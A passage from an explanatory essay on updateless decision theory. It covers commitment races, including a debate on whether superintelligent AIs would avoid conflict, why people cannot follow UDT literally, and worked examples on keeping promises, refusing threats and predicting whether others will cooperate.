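Wyeth proposes instead that an agent use EDT to choose its future policies, based on everything it knows now. Forum writers call the result "Son of EDT" because it is what an EDT agent would turn itself into. It commits to one-boxing if it expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, but it doesn't pay an Omega it first hears about after the coin has landed. Wyeth considers this reasonable. However, an EDT agent that can rewrite itself as soon as it exists may commit to policies while it knows almost nothing, just as a UDT agent does. Wyeth blames this on giving a new agent the power to change itself, and expects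 an agent that gains the power later to use it more sensibly.

### Commitment races

Being updateless is an advantage against opponents who update. In Chicken, an updating driver who knows that a UDT agent will dare does best to swerve. But when both drivers want to be the one who doesn't respond to the other, each has a reason to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to throwing one's steering wheel out of the car, since the first driver to do it wins.

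In such a race, learning about the other driver is a disadvantage. A driver who sees the other's steering wheel lying on the road has to swerve. Even thinking hard about an opponent can be dangerous, because a good guess about what they will do has much the same effect as seeing them do it. An agent that realizes this may stop thinking and commit immediately.

With the payoffs from Alice's game, suppose each driver expects to lose 1 by waiting, because the other will then dare. Each also thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed to daring. Committing then has an average loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so both drivers commit, crash and lose 10. Each turns out to be a crazy predictor from the other's point of view. Each chose correctly by its own prior, but both priors were badly wrong about the other driver.

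A UDT agent can choose a policy of waiting to learn more, but it has to judge whether waiting is a good idea before it has learned anything. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes two UDT agents in this position as being in "a race to make the most uninformed decision." Their decision is also harder than that of two ordinary drivers, because each agent has to choose a whole policy and has less time to do it.

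UDT helps an agent coordinate with itself because all its possible selves share one prior. Two strangers don't share a prior. If they set aside what they have learned about the world, they lose much of what would have led them to agree.

### Why intelligence may not be enough

Soto argued in 2024 against some people's expectation that highly intelligent AIs will avoid such conflicts by being updateless. An agent that responds to more information can choose a better reply to what others do, but it also lets them influence its choice. An updateless agent uses its prior to weigh this benefit against this risk. Agents with different priors will weigh these differently, so they may adopt policies that lead to conflict. They can't correct this by learning about each other, because each has to decide whether to respond to what it learns before learning it.

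Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent needn't fear information, since it can respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and explained that the problem is having to decide in advance which information should affect one's choices, rather than fear of learning. Yudkowsky's reply works for a single agent, but it doesn't show that two agents with different priors will choose compatible policies. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky has agreed that commitment races involve a structural problem he doesn't know how to solve.

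Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself. Likewise, agents that get better at finding ways to cooperate also get better at finding ways to exploit each other. Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AIs would converge on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

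*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist such pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving only the claim that the method could keep a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster.

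One of Soto's readers proposed punishing bullies just enough to make bullying unprofitable. If Alice and Bob tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would lose 0.5 on average. Suppose Bob commits to daring instead, and Alice responds by daring 6% of the time. Bob then loses 0.6 on average, which is worse for him than the coin toss. Alice loses 1.54 on average, compared with 1 if she always swerved. Soto replied that Bob may have a different idea of what is fair and adopt a policy of punishing anyone who doesn't accept it. Whether Alice's policy deters him or leads to a crash then depends on what each believed about the other before they chose.

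## Why people cannot follow the theory literally, and what they can do

To follow UDT exactly, a person would have to compare every possible policy and know how their choice is connected to other people's forecasts. They would also need the beliefs they held before learning anything, and values that never refer to them in particular. Nobody meets these conditions. The number of policies is the easiest obstacle to get around, though it looks like the worst.

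### The number of policies

Suppose someone deciding whether to take a job will first learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about it. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A policy assigns "accept" or "decline" to each set, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. That is about 10³⁰⁸, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

An ordinary job offer requires almost none of this search. If the result of accepting after one set of answers doesn't depend on what the person would have done after another, a planner can settle each case separately, as with the umbrella. That takes 1,024 comparisons between two acts, and a person who waits for the answers needs to make only one. If a predictor's behavior connects three of the cases, the planner must compare the eight ways of acting in those three, but can still settle the other 1,021 one at a time.

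But connections between cases can make planning much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that forget what they knew. The same mathematics describes an agent that exists in several copies or that someone else simulates. If the agent remembers everything, a computer can find the best ex ante plan in a time that grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. If the agent forgets, the task is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve many problems for which no fast method is known. The task is NP-hard even if the agent faces only one kind of decision and no course of events is more than three steps long.

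In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on 61 such problems. A commercial program that guarantees finding the best plan worked only on tiny ones. They therefore looked for plans that a CDT agent would have no reason to depart from at any single decision, and found these much faster. The absent-minded driver's best plan meets this condition, but so do some bad plans. When finding the best plan is too hard, a planner may have to settle for one that an updating agent would accept.

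People also cannot maximize expected utility exactly. In his chapter *Bounded Rationality*, Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the person already accepts, so an ideal agent would give it. Schwarz also describes a robot with beliefs and desires about just 50 unrelated propositions. Without simplifying assumptions, it would have to store a probability and a utility for each of 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion.

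People can't follow model-based consequentialism exactly either, so a fair comparison must use approximations of both theories. Approximating model-based consequentialism requires thinking only about the situation one is in, while approximating UDT also requires deciding which other situations matter. That decision is difficult for reasons that have little to do with computing power.

### Knowing how one decides

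In September 2023, Dai published a list of seven unsolved problems that work on UDT had raised. One is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and its inputs as strings of symbols. Such an agent can treat the connection between its decision and someone else's as a mathematical problem, even if a hard one. People have no such description of themselves, and Dai asked how they should reason about these connections.

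A reader replied that people reason all the time as if others will decide as they do. They say that democracy would fail if nobody voted, or that we would live among heaps of trash if everyone threw away their bottles. Other people's similar backgrounds and reasons are some evidence that they will decide as we do, even if nobody has seen any source code. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher developing a related mathematical theory, suggested that people may have something like unconscious access to their own code, in the form of an intuitive sense of which minds count as themselves.

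These replies show that people can recognize such connections, but not that they can measure them. Suppose carrying an empty bottle to the trash lowers a park visitor's utility by 1 unit, and each bottle left on the grass lowers every visitor's utility by 0.001. If 10,000 visitors decide the same way for the same reasons, a policy of dropping bottles lowers each visitor's utility by 10 units, and UDT recommends using the trash can. If only 50 visitors share this visitor's way of deciding, their bottles lower each visitor's utility by 0.05, and a selfish visitor should drop the bottle. Asking "What if everyone did that?" assumes the larger number. A visitor has no way to find out whether 50 or 10,000 is closer to the truth, and thinking longer won't help much.

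This is a serious obstacle when the answer depends on the strength of the connection. It matters less when the stakes are very uneven, as in counterfactual mugging, where even a weak connection is enough to justify paying.

### Beliefs from before the evidence

Nobody remembers having a prior that covered everything they would later learn. Newborns have no beliefs about coins or predictors, and adults forget most of their evidence. Schwarz says he can't remember what he had for dinner last Monday, whereas an ideal agent would remember every dinner. People also can't recover the prior from their present beliefs.

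For a single bargain, though, a person needs only a small part of the prior. Anyone who hears Omega's offer can work out that the coin had an even chance of landing tails, even if they had not thought about it beforehand. They can often estimate the chance of needing a neighbor's help or falling ill, too. If they had overlooked a possibility, they can ask what probability they should have given it, as an open-minded updateless agent does.

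People find it much harder to say how likely they were to exist, or how much weight to give worlds whose inhabitants reward people for refusing Omega. They cannot get definite answers from memory or reflection. The lack of a prior is therefore a minor problem for everyday agreements but a severe one for anyone who wants a policy for every possible world.

### Caring about oneself

Dai also lists *indexical values*, which refer to "me", "here" or "now". UDT's utility function leaves them out, yet most people care more about their own pain than a stranger's, and more about today's pain than next year's.

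In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility could depend on its own perceptions.
- It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of itself.
- It could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

Only the second kind of agent keeps the same values as it learns, but it relies on a detailed description of itself, and people aren't born with one in their brains. The other two kinds refuse to pay Omega and also have reason to change themselves.

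Dai's example is an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist could become either one, so the first option is worth ½ unit on average and the second is worth 1. The egoist therefore hopes the copy will choose the second. But once the copy exists, it cares only about its own pleasure and takes the 1 unit.

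A reader objected that a person doesn't need a detailed self-description, because a brain can refer to whatever body it is in. This explains how selfishness is possible without such a description, but it doesn't remove the conflict, since after the copying each brain refers to a different body. Dai saw several possible responses but didn't know which was right. People could freeze their present selfish values. They could go back to the values they had before their observations changed them, though someone who went all the way back would no longer be selfish. Or, if they would rather not become too alien, they could keep a way of deciding that looks irrational.

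Selfishness causes less trouble for a person who will never be copied or simulated. They can rank histories by how well a particular named person fares in them, which is enough for most everyday bargains. A bias toward the present is harder to fit into the theory, because "today" refers to a different day each time the person decides.

### Dai's doubts about the theory

Most of the problems on Dai's list apply to an AI as much as to a person. They include commitment races, the lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals, and the success of a few CDT agents among many UDT agents. Dai also noted that games between UDT agents are generally more confusing than games between CDT agents, and asked where an agent's preferences about its copies are supposed to come from.

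Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. At first it had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open. Kosoy replied that her later work supports the intuition behind UDT, though not any of the early attempts to formalize it. She withdrew some of her claims about that work during the discussion. Dai remained doubtful, having often seen new problems appear just when a philosophical solution seemed close.

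### Four reasons to act as if one were updateless

People start out with beliefs, values and intuitions about choice that are mostly not updateless. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Julian Stastny (2023) identifies four reasons that could lead such a person to act as UDT recommends.

A person can make a standing commitment of the kind commitment theory recommends, choosing it by their present beliefs. This gives them a reason to pay if Omega asks in the future, but not if Omega has already asked. If Omega has made its forecast but not yet asked, someone who started from EDT may still commit to paying because the commitment is evidence of a favorable forecast, but someone who started from CDT won't.

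Someone who has seen heads may believe that a world where the coin landed tails also exists, and care what happens there. If they value a dollar in that world at more than one cent in their own, it is worth paying $100 here for $10,000 there. This reasoning works even if Omega's request comes as a complete surprise. It doesn't work for a CDT agent, because their payment causes nothing in the other world. Stastny finds it nonsensical to care in this way about worlds where a digit of pi is different.

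Someone who might be a simulation that Omega is running to make its forecast has a reason to pay even under CDT. This argument has difficulties with self-locating beliefs, and Stastny points out that a predictor might use a rough simulation that behaves differently from the real person. It might also give the simulated person different goals. If the real person wants paper clips and the simulated one wants staplers, neither has a reason to help the other.

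A person may adopt UDT directly out of dissatisfaction with CDT and EDT. Stastny thinks the strongest motive for this is that updating theories rely on self-locating beliefs, which can lead an agent into bets it is certain to lose. But the person still has to choose a prior and decide whether to be updateless about mathematics.

| Reason | Omega's request comes before any commitment | Omega bets on a mathematical fact one has always known |
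|---|---|---|
| A standing commitment | refuse | refuse |
| Caring about other worlds | pay, if the other world exists | refuse |
| Possibly being a simulation | pay | unclear |
| Rejecting the alternatives | pay | depends on the version of UDT |

Of the four reasons, a standing commitment is the easiest for a person to accept, since it starts from beliefs and values they already have. Stastny considers it relatively unproblematic. It is also the most limited, because it never justifies setting aside something they knew when they made the commitment. The other three reasons justify more, but each requires accepting a disputed view about what exists, who one might be, or what rationality is.

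### Promises, rules and threats

People can approximate UDT without calculating anything if they ask what they would have agreed to beforehand, keep promises, follow rules and refuse to give in to threats. Schwarz cites a similar shortcut from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. A person can catch a ball without working out its path, by moving to keep the angle at which they see it within a certain range.

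Many people keep promises even at a cost to themselves. In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) offered online workers either 5 cents, or 15 cents if they promised to return 5 later. Nobody could force them to pay. Of those who took the larger sum and typed out a promise, 95% returned the money. In a comparison group that could return money but hadn't promised to, 33% did. When the larger sum was $2 and the repayment $1, the figures were 89% and 11% among participants who had understood the task. Most of those who kept a promise cited norms or the agreement they had made.

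These workers weren't following UDT, at least if they cared only about money. The researchers gave 15 cents to everyone who promised, whether or not they would keep their word, so a policy of breaking the promise earned 15 cents and keeping it earned 10. Habitually keeping promises leads people to do what UDT recommends when others can tell who is trustworthy, but costs them a little when nobody can. Promise-keepers may also be trusted less than they deserve. On average, other participants guessed that 58% of people had kept the typed promise.

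Rules and intentions can work in a similar way for people who come to care about keeping them. Schwarz notes that people dislike revising their intentions, and that habits also motivate them. For such people, model-based consequentialism also recommends following through, whereas UDT recommends the same act even to someone who doesn't care about the rule.

To judge a rule against giving in to threats, a person needs some idea of how threats arise. Suppose a customer demands $50 from a shop owner and threatens to post a false review that would cost the owner $400. If owners who would refuse receive fewer than one eighth as many threats as owners who would pay, refusing loses less. But if the customer sends the same message to every shop in the country without knowing anything about the owners, one owner's refusal prevents no threats. Refusing could still be the best policy if enough owners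 reason alike, so that their shared policy determines whether such threats are profitable. An owner who wants to know whether that is true faces the same difficulty as the visitor with the bottle.

### Repaying a favor

Ben is about to move abroad. His neighbor Ana offers to spend Saturday helping him pack if he will spend Sunday mending her fence, and he agrees. By Saturday evening, the packing is done. Ben will never see Ana again, they have no friends in common, and nobody can make him stay. The help raised his utility by 10 units, and mending the fence would lower it by 4.

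Under model-based consequentialism, Ben decides based on what he now knows. He has already had the help, and nothing he does on Sunday can change that. Mending the fence is worth −4 and leaving is worth 0, so he leaves. He would stay if he valued Ana's welfare or his own honesty enough to outweigh the 4 units.

Under UDT, Ben compares policies as if Ana had not yet decided whether to help him. Let r be the chance that she helps him if he is someone who would repay her, and n the chance that she helps him if he is not. A policy of repaying is worth r × (10 − 4) = 6r, and a policy of leaving is worth 10n. Repaying is better if r is more than 10/6 (about 1.67) times n.

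| How Ana decides | r | n | Policy of repaying | Policy of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She judges Ben's character well | 0.90 | 0.30 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| She judges it poorly | 0.62 | 0.58 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| She helps anyone who agrees | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 9.0 |

Under UDT, a selfish Ben should mend the fence only if Ana judges him accurately. If he also feels some gratitude, which makes repaying her worth 2 units more to him, the policy of repaying is worth 8r, and r has to be only 1.25 times n. Under model-based consequentialism he should still leave, since repaying now leaves him 2 units worse off overall.

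The everyday question "Would I have agreed to this beforehand?" gives a different result. Ben would have agreed in all three cases, because exchanging a day's work for a day's help leaves him 6 units better off than no deal. But UDT also considers the policy of accepting the help and leaving, which is better in the last two cases. To approximate UDT, Ben should ask whether Ana would have helped him if he had been planning to leave. He may not judge this fairly on Saturday evening, when it would suit him to conclude that she couldn't have known, so he has a practical reason to settle on a rule before receiving any favors.

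### When nobody is predicting well

Philosophers' examples usually specify a very accurate predictor, but ordinary people are often poor at judging strangers. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, showed 300 people photographs of players who had either cooperated or defected in a prisoner's dilemma. The viewers knew that half the players in each set had cooperated. They guessed right 50.8% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. They correctly identified 53.7% of the cooperators, but also mistook 52.1% of the defectors for cooperators.

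In that game, each player got 90 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 160 and the cooperator 10. Suppose a player's partner sees only the player's photograph and cooperates if the player looks cooperative. At the rates Lohse and colleagues found, a policy of cooperating would earn the player about 53 points on average, and a policy of defecting about 98. If the partner were equally accurate at identifying cooperators and defectors, cooperating would be the better policy only if the partner were right more than 71% of the time. So a person who cooperates here because "people can tell" is misapplying the theory.

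Meeting someone may help people predict whether that person will cooperate. Lohse and colleagues cite several experiments in which people predicted cooperation better than chance after a brief encounter or from silent video clips. But Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) found in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* that students who had just talked in groups of three couldn't reliably tell who would defect.

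Being predicted accurately doesn't always give someone a reason to cooperate. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) had 422 people guess how 94 players would act in a repeated game. The guesses beat chance, but those based on photographs or videos were no more accurate than those based only on the player's gender. In the first round, 86% of the women and 61% of the men cooperated. An observer who judges by gender alone would expect the same of a particular man whatever his policy, so the man gains nothing by being more cooperative than expected.

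In Schniter and Shields's experiment, people guessed more accurately once they knew what each player had done in the first round. Past behavior reflects a person's policy, but people also have an ordinary causal reason to behave well when others will see what they do and respond. Friends and colleagues have this reason too, because although they may know each other well enough to make good predictions, they usually expect to meet again. The two theories are most likely to give different advice when a perceptive observer makes a decision about someone who will face no further consequences for what they do afterward. If the observer isn't perceptive, that person loses by acting as though the observer were, unless they value the act for its own sake.

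### A standard and a procedure

In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by Bermúdez, Buchak (2009) notes that people use decision theory to guide their own acts, while theorists use it to assess, predict and explain what others do. MacAskill distinguishes a decision *procedure* from a criterion of rightness, or *standard*, and a theory can be correct as a standard even if it is useless as a procedure.

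Schwarz defends expected utility by arguing that the principle says which acts a rational agent chooses but doesn't tell the agent to calculate anything. Calculating can even be a mistake, since it takes time and effort that an agent could save by simply making the best choice. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) argues that an ideal agent still gives researchers an upper limit against which to measure real decisions, even though people lack the unlimited thinking power and well-defined preferences that decision theory assumes.

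In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) wants a theory of rationality to stay closer to what agents can do. If "ought" implies "can", people aren't irrational for failing to make calculations that are impossible for them. A good theory should then identify which way of deciding works best given limited time, memory and energy. By this test, exact UDT and exact expected utility maximization both fail as standards for people, so one would have to compare practical habits such as keeping promises or deciding each case afresh.

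If Schwarz is right that a standard need not be something people can calculate, neither the number of policies nor people's forgetfulness is an objection to UDT. People's ignorance of their own algorithms is not an objection either, as long as there is a fact about how a forecast depends on the algorithm. In the same way, a person may not know that 82,717 is 181 × 457, but the answer exists and they can get closer to it.

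Some of the other obstacles can't be dismissed this way. If nothing determines which prior a person should use, UDT gives no answer in cases that depend on the prior, so people can't approximate one. Without a theory of logical counterfactuals, it also gives no answer when the problem doesn't specify how a forecast depends on the choice. And if a person's values are irreducibly about "me" and "now", the best policy by UDT's utility function isn't the best policy by theirs. These are faults in the theory itself, and they would remain even if people had unlimited thinking speed and memory.
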